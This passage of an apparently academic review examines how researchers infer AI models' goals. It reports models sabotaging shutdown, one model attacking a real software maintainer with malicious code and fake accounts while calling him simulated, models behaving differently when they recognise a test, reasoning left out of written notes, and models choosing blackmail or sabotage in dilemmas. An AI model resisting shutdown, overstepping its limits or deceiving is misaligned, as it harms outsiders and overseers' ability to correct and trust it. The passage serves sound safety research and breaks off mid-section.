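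Xu and Rivera looked for signs of goal-directedness in general, not for a particular representation. They fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, scoring some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) and others on one random token per sequence. They meant this as a rough counterpart to dense and sparse rewards. A classifier trained on the activations could separate the two groups, even when the copies had been trained on a different set of problems. It placed copies scored on ten tokens between the two groups.

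Xu and Rivera had trained the models themselves, so they could check whether the classifier was right, but only about how the models were trained. Even if sparse scoring does make a model more goal-directed, they did not use the classifier to tell one goal from another, and all the copies were learning the same task.

### From representations to goals

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that beliefs and desires require both representing the world and having stable dispositions to act, and they ask separately whether language models do each. They take five conditions for representation from philosophical theories. An internal state should carry information about what it represents, influence what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and have gained its role through a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five.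 Othello-GPT is their main evidence for the first two, and they treat training as the process of selection.

Selection is the kind of wider context that Virgo and colleagues thought might favour one consistent interpretation over another. It may help identify a program's beliefs, since a state that tracked the board badly would have led to worse predictions during training. It helps less in identifying goals, because training favours whatever produces the rewarded behaviour, and several goals may produce it equally well.

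Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about dispositions to act. Some of the best evidence for such dispositions comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. This behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal. But the agents' objectives come from a user's instructions, and their behaviour reflects pretraining, fine-tuning and prompts, which may conflict. The objection Goldstein and Levinstein take most seriously is that a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal.

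They offer two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one agent's goal is to win at chess and the next one's is to write a good poem. Or perhaps a single lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, leads to different behaviour in different conversations. Both replies can fit the same transcripts, even though they imply different goals. But in a game against a user who clearly hated losing, an agent whose goal was to win would still try to win, while one whose goal was to please the user might let them win.

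In that case a well-chosen conversation would be more useful than a probe. But Goldstein and Levinstein expect internal evidence to make the question easier for anyone who, like Fodor, thinks that beliefs and desires are internal representations with the right causal role. Researchers can inspect every activation in a language model, which nobody can do with a human brain, though they still have much to learn about what those activations do. They have used circuit tracing, which follows the chain of steps from an input to an output, to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for a rhyming word before it writes the line leading up to that word. The model represents the result before it takes the steps towards it, as the first maze robot does with its target cell.

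Explaining a rhyme falls far short of explaining everything a model is aiming at, and the leading laboratories no longer treat complete explanations as their main objective. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Explaining a network's mechanisms in full has proved difficult. Tools that translate activations into text have been more successful, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

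Lindsey explains that such tools are becoming more necessary because models' written reasoning may reveal less of their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team also investigates incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. After an attack, an investigator may want to know whether the model represented its target as real or as part of a test. Internal evidence could show which, even if several goals still fit the attack.

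## Tests of goals in language models

A language model takes its goals partly from its instructions. A researcher can therefore give it a goal and see how hard it works toward that goal, or give it two conflicting goals and see which one it follows. Most of the evidence about these models' goals comes from such tests, and most of the results fit more than one goal description.

### Ability held back

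A model that does a task badly, like the mouse that sometimes misses its cheese, may be unable to do better or may not be trying. Everitt and colleagues designed their tests to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as the share of its own ability that a model applies to the goal in its prompt:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c]-\mathbb{E}[R_0]}$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the model's actual return, $R_0$ is the return from random actions, and $R_c$ is the return the model would get if it fully used its abilities.

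To estimate $R_c$, the researchers test the model on each part of a task separately. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible two-block tower from a few blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block any number of times, but a reading is typically wrong by 10 per cent of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 towers by adding these recorded errors to the true heights and picking the two blocks with the highest estimates.

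Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high. A random pair averages 16 centimetres, and the tallest pair is 18. If a model measures well enough to average 17.8 but its towers average 17.2, it scores (17.2 − 16)/(17.8 − 16), or about 0.67. A model that measures only well enough to average 17.2 would score 1 for the same towers.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. No model got a full score on the measuring task or on a longer task that combined measuring, planning and building, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short by little enough that it could be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then started building. Its readings for two of the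 blocks differed by only 0.12 centimetres, while a typical measurement error was about 1 centimetre.

This behaviour can be described as half-hearted pursuit of a tall tower or as full pursuit of a goal that includes finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have fine-tuned models to keep their answers short. Suppose the model values avoiding each extra message as much as 0.2 centimetres of tower height. If another reading would add only 0.1 centimetres on average, stopping is optimal. This goal can also explain why models measure more when they are asked only about height. Accuracy is then the only aim, whereas in the tower task it matters only if it changes which blocks the model picks. An experimenter could let the model request ten readings in one message. If the model still asked for a single reading, a dislike of long answers would not explain it.

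The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and the order mostly held on a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. The score therefore seems to reflect a lasting property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well short of what its abilities allowed.

A model can also pursue its instructions too single-mindedly. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, gave nine models control of a desktop computer and set them 90 tasks that they should have questioned or refused. In one, the user asks the model to protect confidential files by giving everyone permission to read and change them. On average, the models set out to take the undesirable action in 80.8 per cent of tasks and completed it in 41.3 per cent. The small model Qwen2.5-7B completed it in only 21.1 per cent but set out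 to in 84.4 per cent, so its low completion rate was mostly due to limited ability.

These rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced the behaviour. The results also fit either a model that cares only about carrying out the request or one that cares about the user's files but fails to notice the contradiction. Prompts that told models to consider safety and context, or to reflect before acting, reduced the failures but left many. An inattentive model would improve after such a reminder, but so would a model that cared only about instructions, because the reminder is an instruction too.

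### Choosing between outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that nobody had put in the prompt. They showed models pairs of outcomes, made them choose one, and fitted a utility function to the choices. Each outcome $x$ gets an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, and the model should choose $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

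where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models made more coherent choices, with fewer cycles like those of the diner who kept swapping pizzas. Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The order of the options can affect the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2024), Zheng and colleagues found that models favour particular option letters, such as "A", whatever the options are. *Utility Engineering* deals with this by asking each question in both orders and averaging the results. If a model always picks $x$ when $x$ comes first, and picks it 40 per cent of the time when it comes second, the average is 70 per cent. A model that ignored the order and picked $x$ 70 per cent of the time would get the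 same utilities, even though only the first model's choices depend on the order.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that survey-style measures of models' cultural values were highly unstable when the format of the questions changed. Forced choices create another problem. When a test requires a choice between two lives, a model that values them equally cannot give that answer, so any slight habit in its responses can look like a preference.

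Even perfectly coherent answers would not show that a model wants the outcomes it picks. A model that predicted what people usually say about such outcomes would also become more coherent as it learned more, since people mostly agree that saving ten lives is better than saving two. The same is true of a model that played a character with settled opinions. These explanations imply different actions, however. A model that really prefers an outcome should be willing to give up something to bring it about when a task allows, even if nobody asks for its opinion.

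### Resisting shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Its researchers asked models to work through simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the machine would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow itself to be shut down, it still sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100.

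Either a goal of staying running or a goal of finishing the problems would explain this, since a model cannot finish them on a machine that is switched off. A model whose only goal was to follow instructions might also do the same if it treated the instruction to solve the problems as taking priority.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue for this last explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in Palisade's test and found that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting shutdown.

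This is strong evidence that, in that setting, those models had no desire to keep running strong enough to override a clear instruction. It is still consistent with a weaker desire that gives way when the instructions are clear, or with one that appears only rarely, since even 100 runs without resistance would be compatible with a true resistance rate of up to about 3 per cent.

Ambiguous instructions less fully explain the results of Palisade's follow-up runs, reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). Some newer models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to, and in some conditions the rate reached 97 per cent. The rate depended on how clearly the prompt stated the instruction and how strongly it suggested that the model's survival was at stake. Models obeyed the instruction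 less often when it was in the system prompt, which developers use for rules meant to outrank a user's requests. This is hard to explain if models follow whichever instruction has the highest authority. But their sensitivity to talk of survival does not establish that they want to survive, because a model imitating stories about AI would react to the same words.

### When the target was real

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which the model's beliefs matter more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted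 malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI, 2026). The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. If it believed this, it might have had the harmless goal of completing an exercise. To see what would count against that explanation, suppose the model attacks whenever

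$$b > p\,h$$

where $b$ is the value it places on completing the task this way, $p$ is the probability it gives to the target being real, and $h$ is how much it minds harming a real person. Let $b = 1$. A model with $p = 0.02$ and $h = 40$ will attack, because the product is 0.8. So will a model with $p = 1$ and $h = 0.8$. One cares a great deal about people but is almost sure that nobody is there, and the other knows that the target is real and doesn't care enough. Convincing both models that the target is real should stop only the one that cares.

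Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran an experiment much like this. During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and inserted up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator without internet access supplying the responses.

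The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 kept attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. Yet after about four clarifications, it said more often than not, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

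The simplest reading is that Mythos 5 knew the target was real and gave too little weight to the harm, but generally obeyed an explicit prohibition. The model may instead have dismissed the clarifications as part of the exercise while working on the task. It would then attack despite the clarifications but still mostly stop when told to, since a rule against attacking also applies inside a simulation. Its answers to direct questions are evidence against the second reading only if they reflect the belief that guided its actions.

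Järviniemi and colleagues think the beliefs and the goal were not independent. They found 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake world, although it was released in June 2026. It gave more invalid arguments than any other model they compared, including less capable Claude models, and it called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model complete its task. But a model trained mostly in simulated environments might lean towards this conclusion whatever its goal. The increase during the task fits motivated reasoning better, but the researchers did not have the information about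 training needed to decide between the two explanations.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic found two recurring problems in similar incidents in other evaluations. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the inequality, biased reasoning makes $p$ too low and recklessness means $h$ is too low, so on Anthropic's account both the beliefs and the goal were at fault.

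### The same restraint for different reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its reasoning for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
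| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but their stated reasons imply different behaviour if an attack became easier. Opus 5.5 should still refuse, while GPT-5.5 might go ahead. (Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, so its rate might otherwise have been higher.)

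The low scores of the newer Claude models also have two possible explanations. These models may be more averse to causing harm than Mythos 5, or they may have recognised a test of their alignment and behaved accordingly. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2 per cent of the runs, and the newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

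GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs it said, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says that nothing is real. Mythos 5 said that a real person was not real, and OpenAI has found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic.

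### What ape-language research got wrong

Researchers in the 1970s faced a similar problem when they tried to teach sign language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe once signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Some observers thought she had invented a word for the swan, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who had taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied video recordings and concluded that much of Nim's signing followed his teachers' prompts.

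*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025), by a group based largely at AISI, argues that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, risks repeating these mistakes. The paper argues that researchers have been too quick to attribute human traits to models, have relied too much on anecdotes, and lack a strong theory of what they are testing. It calls for more rigorous experiments, with proper control conditions and more careful use of words like "wants" and "deceives".

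The shutdown experiments show why control conditions matter. Sabotage in 79 of 100 runs looked like self-preservation until Rajamanoharan and Nanda changed the instructions. AI researchers are much better placed to run such controls than ape researchers were. Nobody could return Washoe to the same moment beside the water and change one detail, but Järviniemi and colleagues returned Mythos 5 to the moment before its attack 225 times and varied the information it had. Their work began with a single striking transcript, which is a reason to follow up anecdotes.

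Researchers who study scheming can also reply that one attack on a real developer is enough to prove that a model can carry out such an attack, even if nobody agrees on why it did so, whereas one ambiguous pair of signs is poor evidence that apes can form new words. The criticism applies to inferring a lasting hidden goal from what the model did. In Mythos 5's case, a narrow pursuit of the assigned task explains the attack without such a goal.

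### Model, character or system

The tests so far are of "the model's goal", but a language model can write as a helpful assistant in one conversation and as a villain in the next. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes describing a chatbot as playing a character. It uses the game of twenty questions to show how loosely the model may be tied to any one character. A person playing the game has usually picked an object before the questions start. If a user asks the model to reveal its object and then generates the answer again, the model may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies equally well, because it had not settled on one.

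Goals may be similarly unsettled. On this view, a goal belongs to a character, and the model has a distribution over characters. This goes further than Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation creates a separate agent, because even a single conversation can fit several characters with different goals. If the goal belongs to the model itself, it should survive a change of character. The stable ranking in the block-building tests suggests that some tendencies persist across tasks, but Everitt and colleagues tested all the models in much the same role, so their results do not show whether those tendencies would persist in a different one.

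The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions fits both accounts. The model may have been playing a thoughtful adviser when it answered questions and a determined competitor when it worked on the exercise. Or it may have had a single tendency to put the task first, which the questions did not bring out. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, which is compatible with either account. An experimenter could try to separate the accounts by keeping the task the same and changing the role, for example by asking the model to complete the exercise as a cautious security consultant. If the attacks stopped, the goal would seem to belong to the competitor role. But the new role might also stop them by implying a rule against attacking, so the prompt would have to change the character without implying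 such a rule.

A third candidate is the whole system, which includes the model, its instructions, its tools and its written memory. In the original incident, the summaries that Mythos 5 worked from used words like "persona" and "sim" for real people. The model had written these summaries itself, then read them as a record of what had happened. If we draw the boundary around the model during one stretch of work, it received false information. If we include the memory, the system misled itself. (Goals depend on such boundaries in simpler programs too.)

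An experimenter can find out how much each part of a system contributes to an attack by changing that part and keeping the others the same. Järviniemi and colleagues removed the misleading words, and Mythos 5 still attacked, so those words were not necessary. When they put other models in the same situation, the rate of attack varied widely, and Opus 5.5 did not attack at all, so the choice of model made a large difference. Developers can also prevent attacks by changing other parts of the system. For example, a system that cannot reach the internet will not attack an outsider, whatever goal best describes its model. AISI has since tightened security and monitoring in its tests.

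### A wrong goal or a mess

All these explanations assume that some goal, perhaps combined with a false belief, lies behind a model's bad behaviour. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how often failures have that kind of consistency. They run a model on the same task many times and split its average error into bias, the part that is the same every time, and variance, the part that changes from run to run:

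$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose two robots are each meant to stop at 0 on a line. The first always stops at 3, while the second stops at 3 half the time and at −3 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first has an incoherence of 0 and the second has an incoherence of 1. If we assume that each robot's goal is to reach 3, we predict the first robot's stopping point correctly every time and the second's only half the time.

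Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. This held across all the tasks and frontier models they measured. Larger models were more incoherent in several settings, but not in all. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

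The AISI results show that consistent failures happen too. Suppose an attack scores 1 and restraint, the right outcome, scores 0. Mythos 5 attacked in every run of the replayed incident with all 16 clarifications, so its incoherence there was 0. It also attacked in 60 per cent of the 100 simulated exercises, but that rate alone doesn't show how consistent it was. If it had a 60 per cent chance of attacking in each exercise, its squared bias would be 0.36, its variance 0.24 and its incoherence 0.4. If it always attacked in 60 of the exercises and never in the other 40, its incoherence would be 0. Repeated runs of each exercise are needed to show which case is closer to the truth.

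A system with high incoherence may still have a goal. The robot that ends up at 3 or −3 might choose one of those targets at random before each run and then head straight for it. A language model that takes on a different character in each conversation could behave in the same way. Its failures would look incoherent to anyone who recorded only the outcomes, but within each conversation a goal would predict nearly every step. An observer can distinguish this from noise by putting an obstacle in the robot's path partway through a run. A robot that has settled on 3 will go round it, while one that is drifting will not reliably return to its course.

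## Which alignment claims survive several compatible goals

Some claims about a program's alignment can be supported even when its goal is uncertain. For example, an auditor who can't tell whether the robot is heading for 3 or −3 can still predict that it won't stop at 0, where it should. Other claims can't be supported without knowing the goal. People often confuse the following four claims.

| Claim | What would support it | What rival compatible goals do to it |
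|---|---|---|
| **Goal claim**: the system has goal G | Evidence that excludes the rivals, from new environments or internal states | Defeat it, if it rests on behaviour that fits them equally well |
| **Behaviour claim**: in the situations tested, the system behaves as if it had G | Enough test runs in those situations | Nothing |
| **No-harm claim**: no goal compatible with the evidence leads to harm X in a stated range of situations | A bound that covers every compatible goal | Refute it, if even one of them leads to X |
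| **Majority claim**: most compatible goals lead to X | A count of goals and a reason for weighting them as the count does | Nothing by themselves, but the answer depends on the weights |

All four claims depend on assumptions about the system's beliefs and competence. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every goal fits the evidence if an auditor allows every possible planner. Once the assumptions are fixed, further evidence can only remove goals from the compatible set. A true no-harm claim therefore stays true as evidence comes in, but a majority claim can become false because the evidence may remove the goals that led to X.

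### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. It learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which happens when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

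The reward was correct. In every training level, getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same points, so the agent's behaviour fit either goal. The claim about how the agent behaved was true whichever goal it had, but nobody had grounds to claim that its goal was to get the coin.

Even after the coin has been moved, a success rate may not show whether the agent is pursuing it. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's success rate is therefore weak evidence that it had partly learned to pursue coins. It could have done slightly better than the baseline because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

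"Getting to the end" was ambiguous, since the agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which suggests it was just moving right. But the system's critic, which predicts reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and seeing a coin did not noticeably change its estimates. So the two parts of the trained system fitted different goals, and neither fitted the goal in the reward function.

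In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference must have come from the network and the learning algorithm.

More varied training can separate the goals. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level then found them anywhere in the level. Sometimes more variation is needed. In a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread it over quite a large region before the agent stopped using the corner as a guide. *Mitigating Goal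 Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a training method that aims to minimise the agent's worst shortfall from the best possible return, which should favour levels where the intended goal and its substitute require different behaviour.

### The same problem in language models

A language model can also learn the wrong goal in training. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always "A". The reward was right every time, but the models learned to pursue the answer's position. Further training on unbiased questions reversed the change, though unevenly.

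Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad example, such as harmful advice, can also make it misbehave across many unrelated topics, according to earlier findings described in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026). "Give bad advice about this subject" and "behave badly" both fit such training data, and we cannot tell from the data alone which the model will learn.

Language models also complicate the behaviour claim, because they may recognise a test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. Its behaviour diverged when the prompt only implied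 an evaluation. A model might do this because it has overfitted to how tests look, or because complying in tests serves some other objective, and its behaviour within the tests would be the same in either case.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that passing a test shows that a model belongs to a class of policies that all comply under the test's conditions. The claim about behaviour survives, but "the situations tested" must then mean situations with the same cues as the test. A thousand clean runs in an obvious test may be weak evidence of how the model will behave in a conversation with a customer.

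### What every remaining goal rules out

Before anyone moved the coin, an auditor might have narrowed the coin agent's goal to getting the coin, touching the wall or moving right. The auditor could then have predicted that the agent would keep avoiding lava, provided that its skills carried over, because falling in would have stopped it from pursuing any of the three goals. But the auditor could not have been sure that the agent would stop for a coin placed halfway along.

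Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give general conditions under which such a promise fails. They call training *ambiguous* between two goals if both have the same optimal policies in every training situation. Suppose training is ambiguous between an intended and an unintended goal, and that in some situation outside training, optimising the unintended goal leads to very poor performance on the intended one. If the training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it may produce one that pursues the unintended goal in that situation.

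One example is a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict either correctness or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Mistakes in the labels can remove the ambiguity, but in favor of the wrong goal, predicting what the engineer would say. If the engineer's errors follow a pattern that the model can learn, a fully capable model will reproduce them, because only that earns the highest reward.

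The word "may" matters in this theorem because one compatible goal that leads to harm is enough to refute a no-harm claim, but doesn't make the harm likely. Friedl and colleagues assign no probabilities, and real training methods favour some solutions over others, as the preference for yellow gems showed.

The claim that a system will do no harm holds only with limits on its possible goals, the situations it may face or its powers. Bellot and colleagues derived bounds on behaviour after a shift by assuming that the observer knows the goal, or at least how closely the system's own measure tracks it. Limiting the system's powers, for instance by cutting off its internet access, requires less knowledge of its goals, but the auditor must then be sure that the system cannot get around those limits.

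### Counting the goals that favour power

A majority claim underlies much of the concern about advanced AI. Money, resources and continued operation help with many different goals, so a system may well seek them whatever its goal is. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into theorems about Markov decision processes with finitely many states. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to earn future reward from there, over some distribution of reward functions:

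$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V_R^*(s)$ is the best return available from $s$ under the reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for already being there, and the fraction keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to a second state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

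The theorems compare actions by the options they leave the agent. Suppose one action leads to a region that contains a copy of everything the agent could do after a second action, and the agent can reach each action's region only by taking that action. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of the ways to shuffle its values among the states favour the first action as favour the second. A related theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. Under most of the shuffled reward functions, such an agent does not settle in any one given state if it could settle elsewhere, so it tends to avoid shutdown.

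For example, a robot in a hallway can shut down, or it can stay on and settle permanently in the kitchen or the study. There are six ways to assign the rewards 5, 1 and 0 to these three outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is better in the other four. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, staying on is better in 99 per cent of the possible assignments.

These fractions can be treated as probabilities only if every shuffled version of a goal is equally likely, as with independent random rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions are more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward. They also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. The theorems concern optimal policies in fully observable environments, although *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial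 Intelligence* (2022) extends some results to nearly optimal policies. An action that leads to more power is also not always optimal for more goals. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an action that leads to a power of 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, while the alternative leads to a power of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

Evidence about the particular system also changes the count. If the robot prefers the kitchen to the study, three of the six orders remain, and staying on is still better in two of them. If it also prefers shutdown to the study, two orders remain and they split evenly. If it prefers shutdown to the kitchen too, shutdown comes first in the only order left. A claim that holds for most goals may not hold for most of the compatible ones, which is why evidence such as the shutdown experiments matters.

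The share of goals that favor shutdown also depends on the kind of goal counted. The theorems attach rewards to states. If we instead count rule goals, one for each policy, the hallway robot has four, because it has two choices in the hallway and two choices of room. Half of these goals lead the robot to shut down, compared with a third of the possible orderings of state rewards.

### Thorstad's objections

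*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three claims that arguments about power tend to merge, namely that power helps achieve many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue power, and that many would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the last supports the argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's future, and it does not follow from the others. Thorstad uses himself as an example. He could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

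He argues that the theorems do not prove the strongest claim. In them, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and a system could have that power while wanting to help people or save whales. Avoiding shutdown would make a harmful system harder to stop, but that presupposes the system is already doing harm.

His most effective objection uses the counting method against itself. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and the house still has two rooms, the best of the 100 places lies in Dreamland for 98 per cent of shuffled rewards. By the earlier reasoning, most agents would go there and stay. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see all 98 states as much the same, then shuffled rewards are not equally likely, and the original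 count no longer supports its conclusion either.

Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old woman across the road far more than robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffled versions of his values under which he would commit a crime, but it makes him no more likely to commit one. To know how likely a trained system is to have harmful values, we need to know which values its training tends to produce.

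That objection defeats any argument that moves directly from counting goals to assigning probabilities. His reasons for optimism about training are weaker. He doubts that failures like the coin agent's will grow to a catastrophic scale in language models, partly because these models understand moral instructions so well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But Claude Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that its attack would harm a real person, and it attacked anyway, so a model's good answers are poor evidence of what it will do during a long task. By contrast, *The Veto Variable* argues that even an ordinary goal can give a system a reason to avoid human override, so a system could acquire that reason through ordinary misgeneralisation. Neither argument supplies the weights on compatible goals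 needed to support a claim about most of them.

### Training on the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on what training produces. The tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could serve its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22 per cent of cases on average.

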